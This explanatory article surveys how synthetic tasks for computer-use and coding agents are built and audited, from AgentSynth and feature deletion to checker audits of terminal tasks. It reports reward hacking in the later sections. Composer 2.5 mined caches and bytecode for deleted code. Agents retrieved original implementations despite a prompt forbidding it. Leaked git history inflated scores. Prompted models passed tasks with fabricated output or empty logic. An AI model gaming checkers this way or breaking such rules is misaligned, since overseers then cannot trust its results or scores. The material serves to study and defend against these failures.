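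4. A model proposes a follow-up task that starts from the current screen, and the process repeats.
5. A model merges the first *n* subtasks into one instruction, which becomes the task at difficulty level *n*.

The agent handles each subtask separately, but anyone who attempts the merged task has to plan the whole sequence. Xie and colleagues compared this with asking a model for a long task in one go and keeping it only if the same agent could complete it. GPT-5.1 then attempted the tasks from both methods:

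| Task | Makers obtained a solution | GPT-5.1 solved it |
|---|---|---|
| Written in one go: easy | 64% | 60% |
| Written in one go: medium | 33% | 51% |
| Written in one go: hard | 11% | 48% |
| AgentSynth: level 1 | 65% | 62% |
| AgentSynth: level 3 | 57% | 20% |
| AgentSynth: level 6 | 52% | 14% |

This is good evidence for building tasks backwards. Writing the task first produced few hard tasks with a known solution, and the tasks that remained were fairly easy. AgentSynth obtained solutions for about half of its six-part tasks, even though few agents could complete the merged versions.

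The first tests used models from early 2025 with no added planning software. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 18% of tasks at level 1 and 4% at levels 5 and 6, and GPT-4.1 solved none beyond level 3. Later runs added Agent S3, a program that helps a model plan and check its steps, and included GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025:

| Model with Agent S3 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
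|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 18% | 14% | 14% | 10% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 62% | 32% | 20% | 22% | 16% | 14% |

All these models are at least a year old, so the table is more useful for comparing levels than for judging current agents. Each level has 50 tasks, so one task is worth two points. Most of the decline comes between levels 1 and 3. From level 3 to level 6, the average recorded length nearly doubles, from 23 steps to 45, but GPT-5.1 solves only three fewer tasks. This is an early sign that recorded length is a poor measure of difficulty.

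People solved 70% of a sample of 20 level 6 tasks, so most of those tasks are probably sound. Low scores are less certain because the verifier judges success from screenshots. When Xie and colleagues altered successful attempts so that they narrowly missed the goal, such as by saving a file under a slightly wrong name, the verifier passed 12% of them. If every failure were that close, an agent that solved nothing would score 12%. Most failures probably miss by more, but even a few wrongly passed attempts would make up a noticeable share of a 14% score.

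### Tasks that follow what is easy to click

Tasks written after exploration can cover only the screens the explorer reached, and random clicking tends to stay within a few clicks of the starting screen. Fan and colleagues measured this on DingTalk, a workplace app, by counting the steps needed to reach the functions listed in its manual. Random exploration took 105 steps to reach 20% of them and never reliably reached 60%. SEE's explorer reached 20% in 59 steps and 80% in 397.

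SEE improves coverage partly by favouring buttons in the top and bottom bars of the screen, which could introduce its own bias. The DingTalk test measures where the explorer goes but doesn't show whether the finished tasks overrepresent some functions. Shao and colleagues write that over 70% of traces from earlier exploration methods consist of trivial actions such as opening a menu, but give no breakdown to support the figure. *ANCHOR* (2026) similarly criticises short traces and aimless exploration, so it starts each new attempt from a chosen screen with an explicit objective.

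The safety rules in AgentSynth's prompts also forbid tasks that require a login or send an email, which excludes much of what people do on a computer.

### Purposes that nobody may have

A model asked to explain a series of clicks can usually come up with a reason. One instruction in HATS is to look through the sidebar of Joplin, a note-taking app. After three rounds of rewriting, the instruction is to open the sidebar, check that it is visible and go back. One instruction in SEE is to verify an identity on a streaming app by going through the trending videos and the search page, which is a strange way to do it.

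In a similar example from AgentSynth, one chain had the agent type 200 for fossil fuels and 20 for renewables into a spreadsheet, with no units, and begin a pivot table. The merged instruction describes this as preparation for a discussion with a parent about investments.

Human reviewers rated 91% of a sample of 100 AgentSynth tasks as feasible and realistic, meaning that a real user could plausibly complete them with standard software. The pivot-table task can meet that standard even if a user has no reason to do it. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *JarvisGUI*, asked a more relevant question about tasks composed from human-written parts for phones and computers. They found that 46 of 50 were fully correct and reflected concrete needs, while the other four had imprecise descriptions. Their automatic filter had already rejected some compositions as incoherent or unrealistic. None of these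 projects compared its tasks with a record of what users do, so it is unknown how often the guessed purposes match real ones.

### Shorter routes through a merged task

Merging subtasks can also make some of the recorded steps unnecessary. In one AgentSynth chain, the agent looks up a college's graduation date, opens a calendar, scrolls back month by month from March 2025 to June 2024, creates an event on 3 May 2024 and adds a reminder. The level 4 instruction includes the scrolling. The level 5 and 6 instructions require only the finished event, so an agent may be able to type the date instead of scrolling.

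AgentSynth's verifier can pass such an attempt because it doesn't compare attempts with the recorded chain. The recorded length then overstates the work required. Xie and colleagues don't measure how often this happens. They could compare the shortest successful attempt at each task with its recording, as Keren and colleagues did for their customer-service tasks.

In SEE's test set, the same freedom would count against the agent, because the test compares each step with the recorded one. The test already marks some correct taps as wrong. For example, one screen has several "Food" icons, and an agent fails the step if it taps a different one from the recording.

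*OS-Helix* (2026) describes a newer pipeline that explores the environment but doesn't tie the task to a recorded route. A model writes an instruction and the conditions for success, and the pipeline builds the checker separately. The checker must score the starting state zero, which would rule out a task like the Joplin one if the checker judged only the final screen. Any route to the required end state can pass, including a shorter one. Without a recorded solution, however, the makers need another way to show that the end state is reachable.

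## Composer 2.5: coding tasks made by deleting a working feature

A code repository already contains working solutions, which were hard to obtain in the pipelines for phone apps and websites. Its developers wrote the features and, in a well-kept project, tests that check them. A pipeline can remove one feature, confirm that some tests now fail, and ask an agent to write the feature again, using the removed code as the reference solution.

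According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026), the company used this method, which it calls feature deletion, to train the coding model in its code editor. During reinforcement learning, the model began to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor selected and created harder tasks as the run went on. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous model, Composer 2, though it doesn't say how many came from feature deletion. As Composer improved, it began to find traces of the code it was supposed to rewrite.

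### Taking a feature out

Cursor starts with a repository that has many tests. An agent deletes code and files to remove a particular feature while keeping the rest of the program working. Composer then has to write the feature again, and the tests determine its reward.

Suppose the repository is a budgeting program with 40 tests, four of which cover a feature that predicts when a monthly payment is next due. When the feature is removed, those four tests should fail and the other 36 should still pass. Restoring the original code should make all 40 pass. If both checks succeed, the makers know that the four tests depend on the feature and that at least one solution exists.

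As with Dana's flight booking, these runs don't check whether the instruction includes everything the tests require. Suppose it says only, "Add a prediction of when each monthly payment next falls due." One test uses a payment made on 31 January and requires the answer 28 February. A program that answers 1 March also follows the instruction, but it fails. The tests also call the feature by a particular function name, so an agent that picks a different name fails all four tests.

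*AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often tests reject good solutions because of such details. Its pipeline starts from real security fixes. It removes the feature that once had the security flaw, and an agent must write the feature again without being told about the flaw. The agent's version must work and resist the attack. The pipeline produced 679 tasks from 344 repositories in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript.

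For some of these tasks, the original developers had written security tests. Wang and colleagues ran those tests, along with tests they had generated, on 2,450 working solutions by agents, 635 of which were secure. The developers' tests rejected 16.7% of the secure solutions, mostly because the tests required some detail of the original fix. The generated tests, which mainly check whether an attack succeeds, rejected 2.8%. On 33 of the 183 tasks with at least one secure solution, the developers' tests rejected every secure solution. An agent that copied the original code would have passed those tasks, so such tests reward agents for finding it.

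Reflection, an AI company that also trains on deleted features, tries to catch this problem before training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the company's open-weight model Beam, explains that hidden tests check how the restored feature works with the rest of the program and are meant to allow different implementations. For its coding tasks in general, Reflection also has an agent look for requirements that the request and the visible code don't justify. Where practical, the agent writes an alternative solution that fits both and checks whether the tests reject it.

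### Breaking a feature instead

A pipeline can also damage a feature instead of deleting it, so that the task is to repair a bug. *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) summarises the three methods used to create the bugs in SWE-smith, a collection of about 50,000 such tasks. Fixed rules alter the code, a language model rewrites a single function, or a language model undoes an earlier change by developers. In each case, the pipeline keeps the result if a test fails, and a model writes a bug report.

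Sonwane and colleagues suspected that bugs introduced on purpose differ from those programmers make by accident. They had Claude Sonnet 4 produce both kinds in the repositories SWE-smith uses. They got deliberate bugs by asking the model to introduce a subtle fault, and accidental ones by asking it to add a feature without breaking anything and keeping the result whenever an existing test failed.

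| Source of the bugs | Files changed | Net change in lines | Solved by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (real) | 1.2 | +6 | 70.8% |
| SWE-smith | 1.2 | −3 | 65.9% |
| BugPilot, deliberate | 1.3 | +12 | 54.6% |
| BugPilot, accidental | 4.2 | +416 | 41.4% |

The accidental bugs were the most similar in type to real bugs, according to a classification done with the help of a language model. SWE-smith's bugs were mostly logic errors, such as a wrong condition. Most of the deliberate bugs involved one part of a program changing data when another part didn't expect it. But the prompt for deliberate bugs suggested this kind of fault, giving examples such as shared lists and global variables, so their narrow range may reflect the prompt more than the intention to create a bug.

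The accidental bugs are the least realistic in size of any in the table, because each one comes with an entire new feature. The only repair known in advance is to undo all the agent's changes, which removes the new feature along with the bug. An attempt that just deletes the feature passes unless the agent that added it also wrote tests for it.

Training on accidental bugs helped slightly more than training on deliberate bugs or SWE-smith's. Sonwane and colleagues first fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on existing data, then added 1,200 trajectories from one source of bugs at a time. The model's average score on SWE-bench Verified over three runs rose from 49.9% to 51.9% with accidental bugs and to 50.5% with more SWE-smith bugs, but stayed at 49.9% with deliberate ones. The difference between accidental and SWE-smith bugs is about seven of the 500 tasks. A 14-billion-parameter model's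 score fell from 41.1% to 40.4% after the same fine-tuning.

In *SWE-at-Scale*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from DIVE's, tried to learn what real bugs look like from past repairs. They reversed 13,407 historical bug fixes from 688 repositories, so that the corrected file became the input and the change that brings the bug back became the output. They fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on these pairs and used it to add bugs to new files. A second version of the model describes the change in words, and another model makes the change from that description without being told that it will introduce a bug.

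This training produced much more varied bugs than prompting did. After 200 attempts on each of 50 files, 88% of the usable bugs were unique, compared with 62% for one of SWE-smith's methods with a general-purpose model. Bug types within a file were about as diverse as four equally common types, compared with a little over two for the SWE-smith method. Chen and colleagues had balanced the training data by bug type as far as they could, which may explain part of this diversity.

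Three software engineers also compared each synthetic bug with a real one from the same context and chose the one they would be more likely to meet at work. They chose the synthetic bug in 55.9% of comparisons for the direct version and 61.2% for the version that uses descriptions. They would choose perfect imitations about half the time. The higher figures show that the synthetic bugs look plausible, but also suggest that engineers can see some difference between them and real ones.

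The synthetic bugs were also harder to fix. Four recent models solved 70% to 97% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks but only 17% to 37% of those from the description-based version. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the bugs are challenging, but some of the gap may have other causes. SWE-bench Verified is old and public enough that models may have seen its fixes in training, and the generated bug reports may leave out details needed for the repair. Their comparison with BugPilot's accidental bugs is even weaker, because the scores for that method are consistent with a sample of only 29 tasks.

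Both projects keep only bugs that make an existing test fail. Many real bugs go unnoticed until a user reports them because no test covered the behaviour, and developers add the missing test with the fix. Injected bugs therefore tend to be in well-tested parts of a program. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may discard realistic bugs in poorly tested code, and have tried the method only on Python.

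### What Composer found in leftover files

Deleting a feature's source code can leave behind files made from it. Cursor gives two examples from the training of Composer 2.5. In one, the model found a cache left by a tool that checks Python code, worked out the cache's format and recovered the signature of a deleted function (its name and the form of its inputs and output). In the other, it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a Java program, to reconstruct the interface of a third-party library.

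Cursor found these cases with monitoring tools that use agents, and it classifies them as reward hacking. It doesn't report how many it found or how much reward they earned, so it's unclear how common the problem was.

As Wang and colleagues explain, copies of the deleted code survive because task makers usually build the environment with the complete program, then remove the feature from the source files. They start with the complete program because it has to install and run before anyone can test it. Anything the build produced stays on the disk, including compiled files, caches and installed copies of the package. The repository's version history may also hold the original code, and an agent with internet access may find it on the public sites that host the project.

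When a task is built from a real bug, the fix comes after the task's starting point in the code's history, so the makers can remove everything later and keep the rest. This doesn't work for a deleted feature, because its code is in the earlier history, often spread over years of changes by different developers. In preliminary experiments, Wang and colleagues hid the commits (saved changes) that contained the reference solution, but agents still exploited the remaining history.

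### When looking is cheating

The deletion task is meant to represent adding a feature that the program never had, when there would be no old version to copy. An agent that copies an old version therefore passes without showing that it can write the feature. Copying would be reasonable if a colleague had deleted the payment prediction by accident, since a good engineer would then restore it from the version history instead of rewriting it.

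A useful test is whether the information would exist in the situation the task represents. A cache could not describe a function that nobody has written yet. But a programmer could have the compiled code of a third-party library, and programmers do inspect such code when the documentation is poor. Cursor's second example may therefore be closer to ordinary engineering than its first, unless the library contained the missing feature or the makers had removed its interface as part of the task.

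A task is faulty if its hidden tests call a function by a name that appears nowhere in the request or the remaining code, because an agent can then pass only by guessing the name or finding a trace of it. Cursor doesn't say whether its request specified the signature that Composer recovered. If it didn't, the task was already faulty before the model opened the cache.

When Wang and colleagues measured such behaviour, they counted an attempt only if the agent saw the original implementation or something derived directly from it. They didn't count reading the current code, installing the packages it depends on, reading the visible tests, or listing the titles of old changes without opening them.

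An agent that was never told not to use old code hasn't disobeyed anyone by recovering it. But recovered code earns the same reward as newly written code, so reinforcement learning makes the agent more likely to search for leftovers, whether or not it was told not to use them. The next section covers what else such rewards may teach a model, along with the audits of terminal tasks.

### How often agents find the original

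Wang and colleagues used SusVibes for their measurement, an earlier set of feature-writing tasks in Python with hidden security requirements. They tested 26 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, with 5,174 attempts in total. The environments kept the version history and allowed internet access, but the prompt prohibited retrieving the original implementation.

Agents retrieved the solution anyway in about 830 attempts, or 16%. For one model the rate was 40%. Most found it in the version history, and others found it in installed copies of the package, in some cases inside the software running the agent.

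To identify these attempts, a program flagged suspicious actions, which it found in about a quarter of all attempts, and a language model then read each flagged trajectory. The program's rules were deliberately broad, but they could still miss an unusual route to the original, and the language model could misjudge a case. The 16% figure also doesn't measure any effect on scores, because an agent may look at the original and still fail, or look at it after finding its own solution.

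Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, measured the effect on scores in a different setting. SWE-Bench Pro is a test of long programming tasks based on real changes to repositories, 731 of them public. Its published containers, the packaged environments in which agents work, start from the code as it was before each change. Gupta and colleagues found that they also retained later history, from which an agent could recover the developers' fix. They removed that later history, left the working files exactly as they were, and ran each model five times on both versions with internet access off:

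| Model | Published containers | Cleaned containers | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.75% | 43.39% | −14.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.45% | 50.58% | −6.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67% | 50.01% | −3.66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90% | 56.58% | −3.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.58% | 53.70% | −0.88 |
| Grok 4.2 | 51.57% | 51.02% | −0.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.00% | 54.50% | +0.50 |

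Opus 4.6's score fell by the equivalent of 50 tasks, which put it behind the older Opus 4.5. It led Opus 4.5 by about three points on the published containers but trailed it by about three on the cleaned ones. The Qwen models' scores each have a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so the three smallest changes in the table could easily be due to chance.

Gupta and colleagues also counted the runs in which a model opened the exact change that fixed the problem and then solved the task. These made up 4.67% of Opus 4.6's runs, less than the 6.87 points it lost, so it probably used other parts of the later history too. They made up 5.33% of GPT-5.4's runs, more than the 3.32 points it lost, so it could probably have solved some of those tasks without opening the change.

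The differences between models reflect how they explore a repository as well as how capable they are. Models that inspect the history while exploring gained the most from the leak. When Gupta and colleagues told Qwen3.6 27B to study the history before editing any file, its score on the published containers rose from 51.4% to 66.8%, compared with 49.7% on the cleaned ones. A model that gains nothing from a leak may therefore gain a lot if its prompt changes. The models in the table are no longer the newest, and Gupta and colleagues ran later ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, only on another benchmark.

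The two studies measured different things, so their figures can't be combined into one rate. In AuraForge, agents broke an explicit rule in 16% of attempts, with the internet available and the original feature in the past history. This is evidence that a prohibition doesn't reliably stop agents. In SWE-Bench Pro, 6.87 points of one model's score depended on future history, with the internet off and the models' usual prompts, which is evidence that a leak can distort a comparison between models. Neither study tested Composer or the environments in which Cursor trained it.

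### Removing the answer

As a simple defence, *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) blocked two common commands that display a repository's history and warned any agent that tried either one. The block applied both when stronger models recorded demonstrations and during reinforcement learning. It takes very little effort, since it works across about 13,000 existing environments without rebuilding any of them.

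However, the block covers only particular commands and leaves the history in place. Other commands can display parts of it, and Song and colleagues left internet access on so that agents could install packages. The block also prevents legitimate uses of the history, such as finding out why a developer wrote a function in an unusual way.

They tested the trained models on SWE-bench Verified with the block in place and then without it:

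| Model | Commands blocked | Commands allowed | Attempts that tried to find the fix | Share of those that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 57.8% | 57.0% | 51 | 56.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 61.4% | 58.4% | 28 | 57.1% |

Both scores were slightly lower with the block lifted, by 4 and 15 tasks out of 500, but two independent runs of this size could differ by 15 tasks through chance alone. Song and colleagues suggest that the models searched badly because they had never practised this kind of search. Attempts that searched for a fix succeeded about as often as the rest, which fits that explanation, but it would also fit if the agents had searched mainly on harder tasks and the searches had helped somewhat.

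The experiment shows that the trained models had little to gain from these commands, but it doesn't show what they would have learned with the commands available during training, when each successful search would have earned a reward. To find that out, Song and colleagues would need to train a second model without the block and compare the two.

Wang and colleagues remove material that could reveal the original code, including the entire version history and any compiled files, caches and installed copies that came from the complete program. They supply each repository as a single saved version. To find copies their deletion rules miss, they regenerate the original contents of every file they altered and compare them with every file in the environment. Commands that would reach the internet or install packages don't work while the agent is solving the task, and the researchers add the security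 tests only afterwards, in a fresh environment.

Each deletion can damage the task, so they rerun the tests and undo any deletion that changes the results. If the tests need a file that reveals the answer, they drop the task. They leave copies that belong to another package the program depends on, because that package would also be there in real work. In an extreme case, a widely used installation tool contained its own copy of the library the agent was supposed to repair, and the only fix was to remove the tool.

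Comparing files with the originals works best for finding copies that are still readable as source code. It may miss compiled or cached copies, like those Composer found, unless a rule already covers that file type. The 16% retrieval rate comes from environments without these defences, and a second audit of the same size on the cleaned environments would show how often retrieval still happens. Wang and colleagues still screened out attempts that involved hacking when they collected training data, so they didn't rely on the clean-up alone.

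The deleted features come from public repositories, so a model may have been trained on the original code, and cleaning up the environment can't remove what it learned. Wang and colleagues reduce this risk in their new JavaScript and TypeScript test set by drawing mainly on flaws that developers fixed in 2026. That helps only until models train on data from 2026, and it can't work for a feature that has been public for ten years.

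Reflection added a defence against the kind of leftover files that Composer used. After removing a feature for Beam's training, it rebuilt the derived files from the reduced repository, so that caches and compiled files would reflect the code without the feature. It then scanned each environment for surviving copies of the deleted code and tests. Finally, it had adversarial agents try to recover leaked material and use it to pass, which can reveal routes that nobody thought to include in the scan.

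However, a few failed attempts by an adversary are weak evidence that a task is safe, because training involves many more attempts. Suppose an agent finds a certain leak once in 200 attempts. Ten adversarial trials would miss it 95% of the time. If 1,000 training tasks had a leak like this and the model tried each task 16 times, it would find the answer about 80 times, and each success would make it more likely to search again. The model also improves during training, while the adversary that approved the task doesn't. Reflection doesn't report how many tasks its adversaries broke or how often leaks appeared later.

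During training, Reflection graded each submission in a separate environment and had a model examine the ones that passed. Submissions the model judged to be successful hacks got zero reward. The model looked at the submitted code and the tests, which can reveal code written to fool a weak test. This check is less suited to detecting a copied solution, because the original developers' code is a correct implementation and the evidence of copying is in the agent's trajectory, where Wang and colleagues looked for it.

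## Terminal-task audits: when the checker accepts work that was not done

An agent that recovers a deleted feature from a leftover file still submits working code, but some checkers accept submissions that do nothing useful. Several recent audits looked for such checkers in terminal tasks, where an agent runs commands in a container to install software, repair a server or process files, and test scripts then inspect the result.

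### What two tests can establish

Makers usually validate a generated task by running its checker twice. The checker must reject the untouched environment and accept the one that the reference solution leaves behind. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FACET*, write the rule as a formula. With *s*₀ as the starting state, *s*\* as the state after the reference solution has run, and *V* as the checker, they accept a task if the environment builds, the solution runs, and

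¬*V*(*s*₀) ∧ *V*(*s*\*)

Suppose a task asks for a script that counts the failed logins in a server log, and the sample log contains 37. Three possible checkers would grade five submissions as follows:

| Submission | Script exists | Script prints exactly 37 for the sample log | Script is also right on a second, hidden log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Reference script | Pass | Pass | Pass |
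| Empty script | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Script that always prints 37 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Working script that prints "Failed logins: 37" | Pass | Fail | Fail |

All three checkers pass validation because it covers only the first two rows. The other three verdicts can each go either way, so 2³ = 8 different sets of verdicts on these five submissions would pass. With the first checker, the task is solvable and its reference solution is sound, but an agent can pass without counting anything. The bottom row shows the opposite fault, where two of the checkers reject a script that does the job, even though the request didn't require printing only a number.

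Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model in the Wild*, measured what validation steps add when a pipeline makes computer-use tasks. They regenerated their training data with one step removed at a time and fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on each version. The model scored 21.6% on held-out tasks of the same kind when every step was included, but 3.8% without the step that requires the checker and two model judges to agree on six sample attempts. This supports testing checkers on more than the two standard submissions.

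Removing the untouched-environment test cut the score to 3.1%, but this result is hard to explain. The test had led to only 0.05 revisions per accepted task, so dropping it should have let in few bad tasks. The held-out set also had only 33 tasks, and some of the drop may come from which training tasks each run happened to generate.

### Shortcuts found on request

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues audited 1,860 terminal tasks in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (October 2026). They prompted Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to look for ways to pass the tasks without solving them. The models couldn't see the checker's code. A language model then read the 4,848 trajectories that passed and classified 75% of them as hacks. The hacks came from 409 tasks, 22% of the total. People reviewed the first 49 tasks with a reported hack and found no false alarms.

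Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, an April paper from an overlapping team, give a lower count for the same 1,860 tasks. Both papers report 3,632 hacks, but they spread them over different numbers of tasks:

| Source | Tasks | Hackable (April) | Hackable (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SETA | 1,376 | 241 (17.5%) | 238 (17.3%) |
| Terminal-Bench family | 484 | 90 (18.6%) | 171 (35.3%) |
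| All | 1,860 | 331 (17.8%) | 409 (22.0%) |

Nearly all the disagreement concerns the Terminal-Bench family, a group of four overlapping collections. For one of them, the widely used Terminal-Bench 2.0, the count rose from 14 to 47 of 89 tasks. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (June 2026) puts the overall rate at 16%, so 22% is the top of the range.

SETA's tasks are generated automatically, while people wrote the original Terminal-Bench. SETA was no easier to hack than the rest in either count. The audits group tasks by source, not by whether the solution or the request came first, so they can't show whether building a task backwards weakens its checker.

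Most hacks resembled the empty script or the one that always prints 37. Bercovich and colleagues found that 62% of the hacks passed the tests with no real logic and 29% fabricated the expected output; some did both. In one case from the October audit, an agent had to write a script that diagnoses disks. Its script ignored the diagnostic data and based each verdict on the file's name.

These rates measure how many tasks an agent can pass dishonestly when told to try, not how often agents cheat on their own. Even when told to look for shortcuts, Opus 4.6 solved the task properly in 1,027 of 2,462 attempts, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 38 of 2,163. The rates also depend on the agent's ability. When Zeng and colleagues gave the newer Claude Opus 5 three attempts at each of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, it found a shortcut in 87% of the tasks.

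They then tried to repair the checkers. They first moved grading into a separate container that receives only the files the agent was supposed to produce. Next, GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model than Opus 5, alternately attacked each checker and patched it, for up to 15 rounds:

| Opus 5's attacks that succeeded | Original | Separate container | After patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker hidden | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
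| Checker visible | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Separation stops an agent from tampering with the tests, but it doesn't fix tests that accept a script that always prints 37. An agent that can read the checker can see exactly what the checker fails to test, and such an agent usually exploited even the repaired checkers.

### Wrong answers from ordinary attempts

Coding tasks with a known fix allow a stricter audit, because a program can run both a suspicious patch and the fix and compare their behaviour. Rajan (2026) did this for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*. The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, received the bug report, the tests that the fix must pass and the first 30 lines of the fix. It had to write a different patch that passed the tests without solving the problem.

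The first version of the audit, from June 2026, reported that 28.6% of the tasks were hackable. The comparison later showed that three of the 14 tasks counted as hackable had passed only with patches that were essentially the same as the real fix, so the rate dropped to 22.4%. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate was 57.8% when the model saw an excerpt of the fix and 32.0% when it saw none of it. A patch that behaves differently from the real fix may still be valid. If we count only tasks where the difference appears on an input described in the bug report, the rates are 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5 with the excerpt.

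Rajan also examined solutions that agents had produced for training data in ordinary attempts at the task. One set came from SWE-smith, whose injected-bug tasks are built backwards. Its makers kept each solution because it passed the tests. Of the 873 solutions Rajan checked from this set, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference on a case in the bug report. A language model classified most of these differences as harmless, such as a change in output order, but classified 6.9% of the 873 solutions as wrong fixes.

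In R2E-Gym, whose tasks come from real changes by developers, the same procedure found 5.4% of 485 solutions to be wrong. The two rates are too close to show any effect of building backwards. No person labelled these cases. With a second model's review, the SWE-smith rate would be 6.4% if both models must call a fix wrong, or 10.5% if either one is enough. Some of the wrong fixes contained code for the exact value in the test, which looks like gaming, while others were just incomplete.

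Wrong passes seem rarer on the current leaderboard for DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark. Rajan confirmed that 12 of 1,344 passing patches from five top models (0.9%) were wrong, although prompted attacks succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks. The 0.9% is a minimum, because a patch counted as wrong only if it broke a stated requirement and several model reviews agreed. Rajan notes that TestJack, another audit, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on DeepSWE, using different models and a different rule. The measured share of wrong passes therefore depends heavily on how an auditor defines and confirms an error.

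### Checkers that reject correct work

In some benchmarks, checkers reject correct work, as in the bottom row of the login example, at least as often as they accept work that was not done. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which the tests for at least 59.4% of the tasks rejected correct solutions. Such tests often require details specific to one solution, as the original developers' security tests did in AuraForge.

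Attempts to close shortcuts can make this worse. Rajan had a language model write extra tests to block known shortcuts, and 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result failed on the correct fix. In a run that didn't screen out such tests, a model judge reported that seven of eight hackable tasks had been repaired, but running the new tests confirmed only one.

Zeng and colleagues measured how much patching the tasks hurt honest attempts. When it wasn't told to cheat, Opus 5 succeeded in 93.1% of attempts on the Terminal-Bench tasks before any patches, 71.2% after unvalidated patches and 91.2% after validated ones. Validation required each patch to pass a review, accept every stored correct solution and allow a new agent to solve the task from the original instruction. They needed the new agent's attempt to catch one patch that accepted all 11 stored solutions but blocked a new solution that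 needed an extra file.

Makers can also test a checker with known wrong answers, which they can easily produce from the reference. For 40 science tasks, Rajan spoiled the reference's output by adding noise, shuffling rows or replacing values. Five checkers accepted clearly wrong results, such as a table whose key values were missing. Prompted attacks hadn't exposed any of the five, probably because an attacker looks for an easier way to do the task, and a slightly wrong answer may be no easier to produce than the right one.

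### When the parts of a task drift apart

Many faults of both kinds begin when a model writes the instruction, environment, solution and checker in separate steps. Each part looks reasonable by itself, but together they describe slightly different problems. *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) calls this mismatch "artifact drift", a term from Ivanov and Rana's *ANCHOR* (unrelated to the app-exploration method of the same name).

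In the login task, the two-point test would catch a solution that opens a log file in the wrong place, because the solution would fail. It would miss the problem if the solution and checker both counted attempts to log in as a nonexistent user but the instruction didn't mention them. The reference solution would pass and the untouched environment would fail, as they should, but an agent that followed the instruction could get a total the checker rejects. The test misses this because neither of its two checks uses the instruction.

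FACET, released in August 2026, reduces drift by building the environment before finalising the other parts. A model combines descriptions of related skills into a scenario and outlines a solution. The pipeline then builds and repairs the container. A model inspects the container's files and services before writing the instruction and then the solution. After the solution runs, a model writes the checker from the environment's state before and after the run. Its tasks are only partly built backwards, because the solution outline comes before the instruction but the working solution comes after it.

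Even with this shared environment, only 38% of 7,446 candidate tasks passed validation at first. Repairs raised the total to 6,078. Shi and colleagues also tried three orders of writing on the same 100 scenarios:

| Order | Valid at first | Valid after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, solution, checker | 46 | 83 |
| Instruction, checker, solution | 22 | 63 |
| All three together | 36 | 65 |

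The repaired totals aren't comparable, because the first order had up to five rounds of repair and the others had three. The initial results give a fairer comparison. Among the 88 scenarios that reached validation under every order, writing the solution first succeeded 29 times where writing the checker first failed, and the opposite happened nine times. A gap this large would be very unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.0017). The advantage over writing everything together was 27 to 18, which could easily be chance.

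However, "valid" here means passing the two-point test. A model that has seen the solution's final state can easily write a checker that accepts it, even if the checker would also reject other correct solutions or accept incomplete ones. Shi and colleagues had incomplete solutions for 95 of the tasks written all at once, and these exposed nine weak checkers. They had incomplete solutions for only seven of the tasks written in FACET's order, so the experiment can't show which order produces stronger checkers.

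FACET's checkers contain an average of 23 tests per task, and 54% of unsuccessful attempts failed just one or two of them. Shi and colleagues attribute this to agents overlooking small requirements. Some of those tests may instead check for requirements that aren't in the instruction, and the two causes can't be told apart from the failure counts alone.

TEV, from October 2026, works backwards from a correct final state. For a task about repairing a shop's records, a program first generates a complete and consistent set of customers, products and sales, which Hu and colleagues call the latent world. The program writes this world out as files and damages them in planned ways, for example by duplicating some records, before the agent receives them. The prompt, checker and progress measure all come from the same latent world, so they are much less likely to be inconsistent with one another.

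Hu and colleagues argue that the damaged files determine the correct answer because the program can undo every planned change. But the program has a record of those changes that the agent lacks. If two sets of records could lead to the same damaged files, the prompt needs a rule for choosing between them. TEV's prompts do include rules about which file to trust when files conflict.

TEV also tests more than two submissions. Fourteen attempts to game each task must score zero, plausible but outdated results must fail, and changes that don't affect the meaning of a result must not affect its grade. The checker, the progress measure and the reference solvers share no code, so a bug in one doesn't automatically appear in the others.

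The hidden world also makes partial credit possible, because it contains the correct state after each stage of the work. During reinforcement learning, an attempt earns

*R* = (1 if it passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × progress

where progress runs from 0 to 1. Without the second term, a model that passes 5% of the time would learn nothing from the 66% of groups of eight that contain only failures.

Hu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on several versions of the tasks and tested it on the computing and mathematics part of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks:

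| Training tasks | Reward | Average score | Solved in at least one of five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| A model writes everything, prompt first | Final result | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| TEV's world, but a model writes the checker | Final result | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| TEV | Final result | 0.25 | 0.06 |
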